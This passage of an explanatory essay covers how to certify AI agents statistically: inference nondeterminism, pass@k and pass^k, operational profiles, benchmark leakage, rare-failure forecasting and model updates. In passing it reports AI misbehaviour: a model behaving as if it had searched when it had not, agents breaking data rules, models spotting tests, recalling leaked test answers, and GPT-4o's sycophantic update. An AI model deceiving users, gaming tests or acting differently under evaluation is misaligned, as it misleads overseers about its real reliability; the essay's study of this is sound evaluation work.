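In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by the AI company's researcher Horace He, traced these differences to the way servers combine work for many users. The explanation starts with rounding. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a long addition depends on its order. With three digits, for example, 100.4 rounds to 100 and 100.8 rounds to 101, which gives

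((100 + 0.4) + 0.4) + 0.4 = 100

(100 + 0.4) + (0.4 + 0.4) = 101

In one demonstration, a program using ordinary computer arithmetic added eight numbers, whose true sum is zero, in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

A language model performs a huge number of additions for every token, and the graphics processor (GPU) orders them for speed. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang et al., 2026) gives a simple example. With only one request to process, the GPU splits each sum between two cores to keep both busy, and computes (a + b) + (c + d). With four requests, both cores have enough work without splitting sums, so each computes a + b + c + d from left to right. Servers process requests in batches whose size varies with traffic, so the seller's agent can get slightly different numbers depending on how many other requests the server is handling.

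Identical runs can differ because results change when the batch of requests processed together changes. Many engineers had attributed the variation to the unpredictable order in which parallel cores finish, but when Thinking Machines Lab repeated the same multiplication on the same data 1,000 times on a GPU, it got exactly the same result every time.

At temperature zero, such a tiny change alters the chosen token only if the top two tokens have almost equal scores. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) compared a small model's token choices when prompts ran alone and in a batch of 32. The top token changed in 62 of 32,640 choices (0.19%), all among the 4.3% where the top two scores were closest. If such changes were independent, a 1,000-token conversation would have about an 85% chance of containing at least one, after which the model would be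 continuing a different text.

Fixing the seed doesn't remove this variation at higher temperatures. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) found that changing the batch noticeably shifts token probabilities that lie between about 0.1 and 0.9, so the same random number can select a different token.

Thinking Machines Lab prompted a large open model with "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 distinct texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The lab then replaced the relevant calculations with versions that add in the same order regardless of batch size, and all 1,000 texts came out the same.

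### What exact repetition costs

In a speed test with a smaller model, Thinking Machines Lab took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short texts in the ordinary way. Making the output exactly repeatable raised the time to 55 seconds, or to 42 with a better routine for one of the calculations.

Later measurements of the slowdown range from negligible to severe. *EigenAI* (2026), its developers' own report on a repeatable system, says response time rose by only 1.8%. Zhao and colleagues measured up to 74% less output per second with calculations unaffected by batch size. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that when one of 11 simultaneous requests on a shared server needed exact repetition, all 11 had to use the slower calculations, and total output fell by 56%.

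Better engineering will probably reduce the overhead. Zhao and colleagues keep most of the fast calculations and fill every batch with dummy requests up to a fixed size, so the order of addition never changes. One step of text generation took 32.6 milliseconds this way, compared with 19.4 for ordinary serving and 88.4 for calculations unaffected by batch size. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty saw no changed tokens when they used 32-bit numbers, which store more digits but take roughly twice the memory and computation. They also trained models to prefer their top token more clearly. This cut the share of generated answers that depended on the batch from 53.8% to 38.1%, but lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 points.

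A certifier can't rely on a setting called "deterministic" to remove variation between runs. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested the repeatable modes of two popular serving programs, each in two configurations. Three of the four configurations gave identical results throughout on a Llama model, but all four produced mismatches in every kind of test on a Gemma model. Qin and colleagues' own system, built with computer-checked proofs, matched in all 5,488 comparisons but ran more slowly than the ordinary modes.

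A quick check for batch-size effects could also mislead the certifier. For one small model, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found perfect agreement between batch sizes on texts of 512 tokens. On texts of 384 tokens, the score gap between the top two tokens changed in about half the cases with batches of 8 or 16.

Even a proven guarantee holds only for fixed hardware and software. A certificate that relied on it would also have to name the GPU type and the version of the serving program. A developer who rents a model would depend on the provider for both.

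### How much outcomes differ in practice

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured this variation for coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems with automated tests that check each fix. They combined three models with two surrounding programs and two temperature settings, and ran each combination ten times on every problem, for 60,000 runs. The score from a single pass through the problems varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination.

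Individual results vary much more than that, because lucky and unlucky runs largely cancel out over 500 problems. The measures pass@k and pass^k make this visible. For a task that an agent solved in c of m runs, Bjarnason and colleagues estimate them as

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

and then average over all tasks. C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b runs from a. Suppose an agent solved a task in seven of ten runs. Any five of those runs include a success, because only three failed, so pass@5 is 100%. But only 21 of the 252 possible sets of five contain no failure, so pass^5 is 8%.

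| Agent | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| Devstral-2 | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |
| Imaginary agent with a 34.4% chance on every task | 34.4% | 87.9% | 0.5% |

The first row implies that, over five runs, DeepSWE-preview would sometimes pass and sometimes fail about 37% of the tasks. Luck alone decides every result for the imaginary agent. DeepSWE-preview is far from that, so it must solve some tasks almost every time and others almost never. *Unsatz* (2026), a test of scientific discovery, shows the same pattern. Two agents that had solved a task once solved it again in 70% of further attempts, while after a failure they succeeded in only 6%. One pass therefore makes success on the next attempt more likely, but a 30% chance of failure is far too high for an ordering agent.

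Setting the temperature to zero didn't narrow the spread between runs. With one of the surrounding programs, it delayed the typical divergence between two DeepSWE-preview runs from the 5th token to the 56th and lowered the agent's score from 31.4% to 20.4%. Devstral-2's score hardly changed. A developer who lowers the temperature to satisfy a certifier may end up with a worse agent that still varies between runs.

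Small differences in wording can decide the outcome. In two runs at temperature zero, another model's reasoning about the web framework Django was identical for 93 tokens, then continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. The first run searched a single file and later put its change in the wrong place. The second searched a whole directory and solved the problem.

Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. Their measure of outcome consistency is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of a task's runs that succeed. A task scores 1 if all five runs end the same way, 0.36 if one differs and 0.04 if two do. A model that always fails also scores 1, so a certifier would also need the success rate. Even models from mid-2026 scored low. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones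 or more so, possibly because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

Some recent agents vary much less between runs. *cua-speedrun* (2026) reports five runs of GPT-6 Astra on 50 computer-use tasks. The model fully solved 42 tasks in all five runs, two tasks in four runs, and six tasks in none. That gives a pass@5 of 88% and a pass^5 of 84%, a far smaller gap than for DeepSWE-preview, though on different tasks. On the 44 tasks it solved at least once, it failed in two of 220 runs, or 0.9%. Even this much variation matters to a buyer who wants fewer than 1% of deliveries to go wrong.

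Part of the variation in such studies comes from the grading. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) ran an agent based on the model Kimi 2.6 three times, and its success rate had a standard deviation of 0.70 points. When an AI judge graded the same set of the model's transcripts three times, the standard deviation was 0.79 points.

*Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) covers 584 runs of a single task, in which coding agents tried to improve a program that predicts flight delays. The main experiment ran six pairings of an agent with a model 52 times each and scored the resulting programs by how well they ranked late flights above punctual ones. The highest and lowest of the six average scores differed by 0.0095, less than the typical standard deviation of 0.0107 between identical runs of one pairing. When the researchers compared two pairings that shared a model, using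 three runs of each, the weaker pairing scored higher 28% to 44% of the time.

Ten of the 312 runs in that experiment broke the rules on using data, including the seven that scored highest. A laboratory that ran one of these agents only once would probably have seen no violation.

### What repeatability does for a certificate

If engineers make the seller's agent perfectly repeatable, an investigator can replay the logged conversation after a mismatch and watch the agent record 3 April again. The investigator can then change one sentence of the agent's instructions and see whether the fault disappears. With an ordinary agent, the fault might have disappeared by chance. Hydari and Iqbal recommend such replays for testing before release and for investigating incidents, and want logs to include the text the model received and the tools' outputs. An auditor with the same model and hardware could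 also rerun a sample of logged calls to check that the developer used the certified version.

These are good reasons to want repeatability, but none of them lowers the failure rate. Compare an erratic agent that has a 1% chance of misreading any order with a repeatable agent that always misreads the same 1% of orders. Let p(x) be an agent's probability of failing on order x, and let p̄ be the average over all orders. For one run on a randomly chosen order, the variance of the outcome is

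p̄(1 − p̄) = average of p(x)(1 − p(x)) + variance of p(x)

The first term on the right is variation between runs of the same order, which is the only kind the erratic agent has. The second is variation between orders, which is the only kind the repeatable agent has. The total is 0.0099 for both agents. If the laboratory uses a fresh order for every run, the 299-run plan is equally likely to accept either agent, so repeatability does not reduce the number of runs the laboratory needs.

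The repeatable agent is easier to manage because its failures follow a pattern. Rabanser and colleagues point out that developers can find and fix a consistent set of failures, or put guardrails around it. Until they do, a buyer whose weekly order contains the phrase that triggers the failure gets a mismatch every week, while the erratic agent would give the same buyer about one every two years.

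Repeatability also makes a fixed test suite easier to game. An agent with a 1% failure rate passes every test in a suite of 100 only 37% of the time, but a developer with a copy of the suite can expect to find a seed that passes them all after trying about three. With that seed fixed, the agent will pass every time the laboratory runs the suite, and still fail on 1% of other orders. A laboratory can prevent this by using tasks that the developer hasn't seen.

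The same input now always produces the same result, but a slightly different input can still produce a different one. Rabanser and colleagues gave agents five paraphrases of each task. Most agents coped well with deliberate tool errors and changed data formats, yet many did worse when the request was reworded. A seller's agent with repeatable behavior might always handle "40 chairs next Friday, please" correctly but always get "Could we have 40 chairs next Friday?" wrong. Only testing a wider range of inputs can reveal the second problem, because repeating the first request would never trigger it.

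### Two agents in one encounter

In a negotiation, each agent's output is the other's input. If the buyer's agent asks for delivery "by the 10th" in one run and "next Friday" in another, the seller's agent may record two different dates even if it is perfectly repeatable. The seller's developer can't prevent this, and the buyer's developer may not want to slow down its own agent to help certify the seller's.

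A laboratory can repeat the whole encounter if both developers cooperate and it also freezes the tools, the clock and the timing of messages. Outside the laboratory, the exact conversation it approved will probably never happen again, because the next encounter will have a new date, a new order number and a different stock level. The models read all of these details, and any of them could change which of two almost equally likely tokens a model picks.

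### When variation does no harm

Runs don't need to be identical if every outcome is acceptable. The ordering server that sometimes answered Leeds and sometimes York conformed to its specification, and an agent may likewise phrase the same offer in many ways. Hydari and Iqbal distinguish such differences in wording from differences in action, such as a different tool call or database entry. Variation can even be useful, as in the flight-delay study, where taking the best rule-abiding result of three attempts gave a reliably better program than a single attempt.

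This argument is strong for the delivery example because only the two records count. But the laboratory still has to show that the unacceptable outcomes are rare.

Inconsistent answers can also be a problem when each answer is acceptable on its own. Rabanser and colleagues imagine an airline's agent that approves a refund request in three of five identical runs and refuses it in the other two. Even if the airline's policy allowed either answer, two customers who got different answers in the same situation would have reason to complain. A certificate for that agent should therefore limit how often repeated runs disagree, as well as how often they fail.

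### An experiment that would settle the question

A laboratory could measure the effect of making agents repeatable by running a buyer's agent and a seller's agent in four combinations: neither repeatable, only the buyer's, only the seller's, and both. The agents would need to be built on open models so that the laboratory could run them on servers it controls. A repeatable agent would use temperature zero and calculations whose results don't depend on batch size.

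In each combination, the laboratory would take 500 real orders and run each one ten times with the buyer's instructions unchanged, then ten times with them reworded. That makes 40,000 encounters, which would cost about $1,200 at 3 cents each or $400,000 at $10 each. Rabanser and colleagues have already compared identical repeats with paraphrases, but on commercial models whose servers they didn't control.

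The reworded orders matter most, because the unchanged orders should give the same result all ten times when both agents are repeatable. If results still differ across the ten rewordings of an order about as often as they do with ordinary agents, repeatability is worth having for debugging, but certifiers should give no credit for it. If they differ much less often, a pass on one wording is better evidence about the others, and the laboratory could use fewer runs on rewordings and more on new kinds of order.

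## Can a finite set of tests represent an unlimited range of inputs?

Even if an agent is perfectly repeatable, it has more possible conversations than anyone can test. If each of ten turns can be any of 1,000 distinguishable messages, there are 1,000^10, or 10^30, possible conversations. Running a billion of them every second, it would take about 30 trillion years to test them all.

A random sample can represent an unlimited range of inputs without covering them all. An agent's chance of passing the zero-failure plan depends on its failure rate and the number of runs, but not on the number of possible inputs. For the same reason, a random sample of 1,000 voters is about as informative in a country of 300 million people as in one of three million. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) therefore expresses each requirement for a language-model system as a probability over a stated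 distribution of inputs. The result is useful to a buyer only if that distribution resembles the inputs the agent will receive in use.

### The operational profile

An agent's failure rate is an average over the orders it receives:

p = Σ P(x) · f(x)

Here P(x) is the share of encounters that involve order x, and f(x) is the probability that the agent fails on it. P is the operational profile, the distribution of tasks and partners a system encounters in use. Two companies can run the same agent and see different failure rates because their profiles differ. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) cites a case in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another, so the accuracy a user sees would depend heavily on their mix of questions.

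Suppose the seller's agent fails on 0.1% of routine orders and 20% of unusual ones, such as split deliveries and orders around public holidays. Unusual orders make up 1% of the laboratory's sample but 10% of one buyer's orders.

| Share of unusual orders | Overall failure rate | Chance of passing the 299-run plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (the laboratory) | 0.3% | 41% |
| 4.5% | 1.0% | 5% |
| 10% (the buyer) | 2.1% | 0.2% |

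The laboratory has a 41% chance of certifying an agent whose failure rate for this buyer is twice the certified limit. The chance would be 0.2% if the laboratory had sampled from the buyer's own orders.

Zhao wants reliability claims to specify which users they cover. In the article's example, a version of a customer-support agent that handles billing disputes is acceptable only if the 95% upper bound on its rate of serious failures is below 2.5% for customers with a stated profile. Showing this would take 119 runs with no serious failures. The profile also has to include how customers word their requests, since rewording alone can change the result.

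A new kind of agent has no past orders from which to build a profile. Zhao suggests using a range of plausible profiles when exact frequencies can't be justified. If unusual orders could make up 1% to 10% of the total, the agent's failure rate could be between 0.3% and 2.1%, and a cautious certifier would use the higher figure.

### When use moves away from the sample

Even a profile based on real orders goes out of date. Schools order desks in August, a new supplier brings new products, and a new developer's agent brings unfamiliar phrasing. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tracked how often OpenAI's chat models misbehaved each week. The rates often varied more during one model's deployment than from one model to the next, although changes to the models' instructions may explain some of that variation.

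Certifiers can update the profile by counting the orders that arrive, which *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) describes as recommended practice. A simple running count adjusts slowly. Suppose 1% of a certifier's 10,000 logged orders are unusual, and then the share among new orders jumps to 10%. The estimate from the full log is 1.8% after another 1,000 orders and 5.5% after another 10,000. Certifiers can speed up the update by pooling counts from every company that uses the agent or by dropping old orders.

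A partner that profits from mistakes causes a different kind of shift. Suppose the seller's agent sells chairs at a tenth of the price whenever a message cites a certain made-up policy clause. Perhaps one honest buyer in a million would write such a message, so random sampling would almost certainly miss it. But a buyer's agent that haggles thousands of times might stumble on the clause and then use it in every order, which would make this rare input common for the seller.

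A laboratory can sample attacks from a distribution instead of sampling ordinary requests. Chaudhary and colleagues did this for a small model, Qwen-3 (4B), and found with 95% confidence that it had at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information. A low figure would have been less informative, because a real attacker can choose attacks that the distribution doesn't contain.

Models can also often distinguish tests from real use, which distorts the results if they behave differently when tested. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of conversations from conventional tests as tests, but only about 5% of real conversations.

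### Training towards a published suite

A developer can safely write the ordering server's program to pass the three W-method tests, because a two-state server that passes them is correct on every input. Passing a published list of 500 orders gives no such guarantee for a learned agent. Its developer can train it to handle all 500 perfectly without anyone knowing how it handles other orders.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) distinguishes two ways this happens. A developer may practise on similar tasks without using the test itself, or the actual test items may enter the training data, by accident or on purpose. To look for the first, the paper compared two coding agents on 89 familiar tasks and on modified versions of them. One agent's success rate fell from 75.8% to 62.5% and the other's from 83.8% to 68.0%. Some of the drop may come from the modified tasks being harder.

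The evidence for leaked items is more direct. After answering one question, the model ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out others from the same test set, with their answers, although none had appeared in its input. It reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, including a typo in one of them. When the researchers marked every leaked item as wrong, the model fell from first to last among four models on the average of 20 test sets. That adjustment probably understates the model's ability, since it could have solved some of those items anyway. Two of the other models lost less than two points, so strong results don't require leaked tests.

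In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) measured how much prior exposure to a test's content changes a model's score. Each of 2,048 tasks had four possible answers, and only a secret fact determined which was right. Singh trained two copies of a model, each on the facts for a different half of the tasks, then compared the copies on every task. Across two models and two kinds of task, exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points. The gain was still 3.2 to 10.3 points when Singh paraphrased the tasks, and 2.8 to 5.6 when the tasks used differently structured data or program interfaces, so rewording a leaked test suite doesn't fully remove the advantage of having seen it.

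OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on the 500 software problems that Bjarnason and colleagues used. OpenAI tested models from three companies, including its own, and each model could reproduce the reference solution or exact details of some tasks. In one task, the hidden tests required a parameter that the instructions didn't ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from a later release of the software.

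Publication doesn't always have this effect. *GIM* (2026) tests models on tasks that combine several kinds of thinking, and it has public and private parts. Ratings of 47 model configurations were almost identical on the two parts, with a correlation of about 0.97. A suite may also be useful for a while before it leaks. OpenAI says SWE-bench Verified gave a strong signal after its release in 2024. A certifier could publish part of a suite and check whether applicants do suspiciously well on it. But at failure rates around 1%, a few hundred runs on each part would usually be too few to show a difference.

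### Testing each kind of order separately

If the laboratory is unsure of the profile, it can divide orders into kinds and sample each kind separately, which statisticians call stratified sampling. If the agent completes 299 runs without a failure on routine orders and another 299 on unusual ones, the 1% limit holds for any mix of the two. This is because a mix can have a failure rate of 1% or more only if at least one kind of order does, and the agent would then have at most a 5% chance of passing the runs for that kind.

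The protection becomes expensive as the number of kinds grows. With 20 kinds, the laboratory needs 5,980 runs, which cost $30,000 to $90,000. Even an agent that fails only 0.1% of the time on every kind would have about a 0.3% chance of passing all 20 tests, so hardly any agent this good would get a certificate.

A cheaper approach is to estimate the failure rate for each kind of input and let buyers apply their own profiles. Suppose 150 of 300 test runs use unusual orders and 30 of those fail, a failure rate of 20%. For a buyer with 1% unusual orders, these failures add 0.2 percentage points to the estimated overall rate. For a buyer with 10%, they add two points. If a buyer's profile changes, the laboratory can recalculate the rate without rerunning any tests.

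Reweighting corrects only for differences that the laboratory thought to record. One-fifth of the "unusual orders" might be split deliveries, on which the agent fails 80% of the time, and the rest holiday orders, on which it fails 5% of the time. The average failure rate is still 20%, but a buyer whose unusual orders are all split deliveries would see four times that rate. Choosing which kinds of order to record is largely a matter of judgement. Huo and colleagues report that practitioners' methods vary from project to project and include grouping similar queries and thinking of edge cases.

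### Generated tests and related orders

A program can write fresh tests for every applicant. In Lumos, a programming language by Chaudhary and colleagues, a tester describes a distribution of prompts. The program then draws independent samples from it and calculates a confidence interval for the system's success rate. A generator for the delivery example could combine 200 products, 500 quantities, 365 dates and 50 ways of phrasing the request, giving about 1.8 billion different orders, too many for any developer to memorize the correct result for each.

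But the calculated limit applies only to the generator's orders, and real buyers may write orders in ways the generator doesn't cover. A developer can also train an agent on the generator's output. This does little harm if the generated orders resemble real ones, because the agent is then practising its actual job. If they don't, the agent may improve only at the test. Conversations are harder to generate than single requests. One method that Lumos supports picks a chain of related questions in advance, but a real buyer's agent reacts to what the seller's agent writes, so the laboratory also needs a working buyer's agent.

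Generated orders also raise the question of how to mark the results. Metamorphic testing avoids the need for an answer key by checking whether related inputs produce suitably related outputs. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) applies this to agents by comparing the final state of the system. Two requests that should lead to the same booked meeting form a pair, however the agent words its replies or goes about the task. For the delivery example, a laboratory might use these relations:

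| Change to the order | Expected change in both records |
|---|---|
| Write "Friday 10 April" instead of "next Friday" | None |
| Ask for 80 chairs instead of 40 | Quantity doubles |
| Move today's date and the requested date forward by a week | Delivery date moves forward by a week |

The third relation needs an exception for holidays. Once someone has written a relation, a program can apply it to any number of orders, as *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) points out.

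These tests can find errors that comparing the two agents' records misses. Suppose both agents take "next Friday" to mean 3 April, so their records match. When the buyer asks for "Friday 10 April" instead, both agents record 10 April. The two versions of the order should have produced the same date, so the laboratory knows that one result is wrong, though not which. It may need to run each version several times to rule out chance. An agent that makes the same mistake in both versions still passes, and the share of pairs with inconsistent results isn't a failure rate unless the original orders and the changes to them reflect real use.

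### Searching for failures

Testers can also search for inputs that make the agent fail, either by hand or with another model that generates attacks and learns from the results. Such a search could find the made-up policy clause that random sampling would miss. But its results are hard to turn into a failure rate, because the testers chose the inputs to cause failures.

The number of faults a search finds is also a poor measure of reliability. Zhao cites a study of nine large IBM products in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2.

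A certifier might therefore treat the two kinds of evidence differently. Awkward dates turn up by chance, so the sampled rate is the better guide to honest mistakes. If the search finds an input that makes the agent sell chairs at a tenth of the price, the certifier should refuse the certificate however rare the input is, because partners will have a reason to use it. If the search finds nothing, the certifier can report how much effort the testers made but can't conclude that no such input exists.

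### Forecasting rare failures

A model may answer safely in every test and still have a small chance of failing some of them if they were repeated. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study led by researchers at Anthropic, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use those small chances to forecast failures that would take more tests to observe. They define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. Researchers can estimate this by repeating the query, or sometimes calculate it directly from the model's token probabilities.

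The riskiest query among 10,000 will usually be worse than the riskiest among 100, and the method predicts by how much. It converts each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and assumes that the highest scores follow a straight line:

log(1/n) = aψ + b

Here ψ is the score that one query in n exceeds. The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test set, then extend the line to a larger n. Suppose the line gives a probability of 0.1% for the riskiest query in 100 and 1% for the riskiest in 1,000. As powers of ten these are 10^-3 and 10^-2, so the exponent shrinks by a third when n grows tenfold. If that continues, the probability is 10^-1.33 (about 5%) for the riskiest query in 10,000 and 10^-0.89 (about 13%) for the riskiest in 100,000.

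| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the riskiest query |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 4.6% (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 13% (forecast) |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the risk of the riskiest query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. But the probabilities were so small that the average absolute errors stayed below two percentage points. When 900 queries were used to forecast for 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten.

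This is useful to a developer who wants a warning before release. But a certifier needs a limit with a known risk of error, and a forecast that is too low a third of the time doesn't provide one. The method also assumes that queries after release come from the same distribution as the test queries and that attackers don't adapt. Applying it to negotiations would take a lot of work, since repeating a query would mean repeating a whole encounter.

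Other researchers estimate rare failures by sampling from a model that fails more often. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) creates unsafe versions of a model, collects their harmful answers, and reweights these by how likely the original model was to give them. This can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas ordinary sampling would need 10,000 answers on average to find one failure. Both this paper and *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) estimate the probability for a given input, so the laboratory still has to know which inputs will arrive. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, warn that for the rarest events existing estimators can be biased or return zero, which a certifier could mistake for evidence of safety.

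### Secret tests and the applicant's right to know

The simplest defence against training towards a test suite is to keep the suite secret. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) discusses having a trusted third party run private tests, which is roughly what a certification laboratory does.

Secret tests can leak, though. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes a task that asked for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach. The instructions didn't specify vocal ranges, but when researchers asked the agent Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it gave the four ranges that the hidden tests checked. While solving 63 tasks from the same benchmark, it stated apparent hidden rules on nine of them, while its predecessor did so on one. A laboratory can also reveal its tests by running them, because if the applicant hosts its own model, every secret test passes through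 the applicant's servers.

Secret tests can also be unfair. A developer that loses a certificate will want to know what the agent did wrong and whether the test was sound. OpenAI audited 138 of the SWE-bench Verified problems that its model often failed, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. One problem required a function with a particular name that the instructions never mentioned. OpenAI then recommended a newer suite, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the newer suite's tasks are broken, some because hidden tests enforce requirements that nobody could reasonably infer.

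Applicants can know the criteria without seeing the test orders in advance. Learner drivers know the rules of the road and how examiners mark mistakes, but not what will happen on the route. A certifier could publish the definition of failure, the kinds of orders and the share of each, the number of runs and the number of failures allowed. *M-GATE* (2026), a translation and grammar test, keeps its test set private and releases examples that aren't part of it. *Statement 26*, from the Australian government's guidance on testing AI, requires agencies to define how they will decide whether a test has passed and to keep formal test data separate from development data.

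After a rejection, the certifier should show the developer the failed runs and allow an appeal. This needn't reveal much, because a plan that allows one failure in 473 runs can stop at the second failure, and the developer then needs to see only two orders. The laboratory would then retire both, along with any others that passed through the developer's servers. Replacing them is cheap if a program generates the orders, but not if experts write them by hand. Outsiders still can't repeat a secret test, so the laboratory might publish each set of orders once it stops using them.

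### Comparing predictions with use

Certifiers could settle much of the argument about sampling by checking whether the failure rates they estimate before release match the rates seen in actual use. Williams and colleagues did this at OpenAI with about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5-series deployments. They took real conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. An AI grader then checked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use. After release, the researchers applied the same grader to real conversations with the new model.

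The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. Where a rate changed by at least half, forecasts from replayed conversations got the direction right in 12 of 13 comparable cases, compared with seven for forecasts from OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts. This supports sampling from real use over choosing hard cases, at least for estimating rates.

A very simple forecast for GPT-5.4 is that each kind of misbehaviour would occur at the same rate as in the previous model. The replays were more accurate than this forecast for only 11 of the 20 kinds, though they were more accurate for eight of the 11 kinds whose rates changed substantially. Their worst miss was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator and behaves as if it had searched for something. The forecast from the replays was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies,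 but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay system and the real service, and changes in what users asked had a smaller effect. If the replay system had matched the real service perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. So for these chat models, a recent sample of real use represented later use fairly well. This may not apply to a new kind of agent, which has no earlier conversations to replay.

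An outside certifier usually has no access to such logs. When Williams and colleagues also tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. OpenAI notes on its alignment blog that a sample of 100,000 of these conversations has a 95% chance of containing at least one failure if the true rate is about 0.003%. A sample of that size will often miss rarer failures.

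Replays work poorly for negotiations, so negotiations need a separate comparison. A certifier could take 20 agents, run 5,000 sampled encounters with each, and record a predicted mismatch rate before release. It would then measure the actual rate by comparing the two companies' records for the first 20,000 live orders that each agent handles. An agent that fails 0.3% of the time would produce about 15 failures in the laboratory and 60 in use, just enough to distinguish a twofold error in the prediction from chance. The 100,000 laboratory runs would cost $3,000 at 3 cents each, or $1 million at $10 each.

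If a prediction was wrong, the certifier could rerun the laboratory test with orders taken from live use. If the predicted rate then matched the observed one, the original sample had the wrong mix of orders. If it didn't, the problem would be in the simulated partners, the tools or the test set-up. The certifier should also compare its predictions with a simple forecast that each agent will fail as often as its previous version. If predictions from the sampled encounters were no more accurate than that forecast, buyers would have little reason to pay for them and should rely on checks of live orders instead.

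## Does a test result survive a model update?

An agent's next version may fail more or less often than the last one, depending partly on what has changed. A new model is the obvious change, but the agent can also start behaving differently with the same model.

| Change | Example | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| New weights (the numbers a model learns in training) | The provider trains the model further on users' feedback | The provider, and customers if it tells them |
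| New system prompt (standing instructions before each conversation) | "Keep answers short" | Whoever wrote it |
| New tools or memory | The agent can now look up past orders | The agent's developer |
| New serving software | A faster way to pick the next token | The company that runs the model |
| New host for the same open model | A cheaper provider | The developer, unless an intermediary picks the host |

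The buyer's company won't know about these changes unless somebody tells it. A certifier can ask the developer for the prompt and the tools, but needs the provider's cooperation to check the weights and serving software of a rented model. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), a study of hosted open models, warns that the model name a provider shows doesn't prove which weights are running.

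Even with identical weights, a model can behave very differently on different software. In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer ran the open model Kimi K2 on vLLM, a serving program, and sent it 4,000 test requests. The model made 1,286 valid tool calls on the official service of its developer, Moonshot AI, but only 218 on vLLM, mainly because vLLM left out the marker for the start of the model's reply. Fixes raised the number to about 1,000. Many of the remaining errors were calls to tools not listed in the request, which Moonshot's service blocks.

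Moonshot later found such differences between hosts to be "widespread", according to Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, and published a set of checks for them. The full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each, so a certifier could run it whenever a developer moves to a new host.

### Updates that passed their tests

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company's standard tests had generally looked good, and that the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, and none of the release tests measured sycophancy. Two days after the release was complete, user feedback and early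 monitoring had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the old version the next day.

OpenAI's update combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but testing them separately missed their combined effect. OpenAI expected the update's effect to be subtle, so it didn't announce the update in advance. A certification scheme that exempts small updates from testing would probably have exempted this one.

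In August and September 2025, infrastructure bugs caused problems with Claude's performance without any change of model. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes a routing error, a misconfigured group of servers and a fault in a compiler, the program that translates code for a particular chip. In the worst hour, the routing error affected 16% of requests to the model Sonnet 4. In its status notice *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic dates one bug from 5 August to 4 September and thanks users for the detailed reports that helped to find the faults. There was no release to prompt a round of tests, and the company's routine checks evidently missed the problem. Anthropic promised to run more sensitive evaluations, and to run them in more places.

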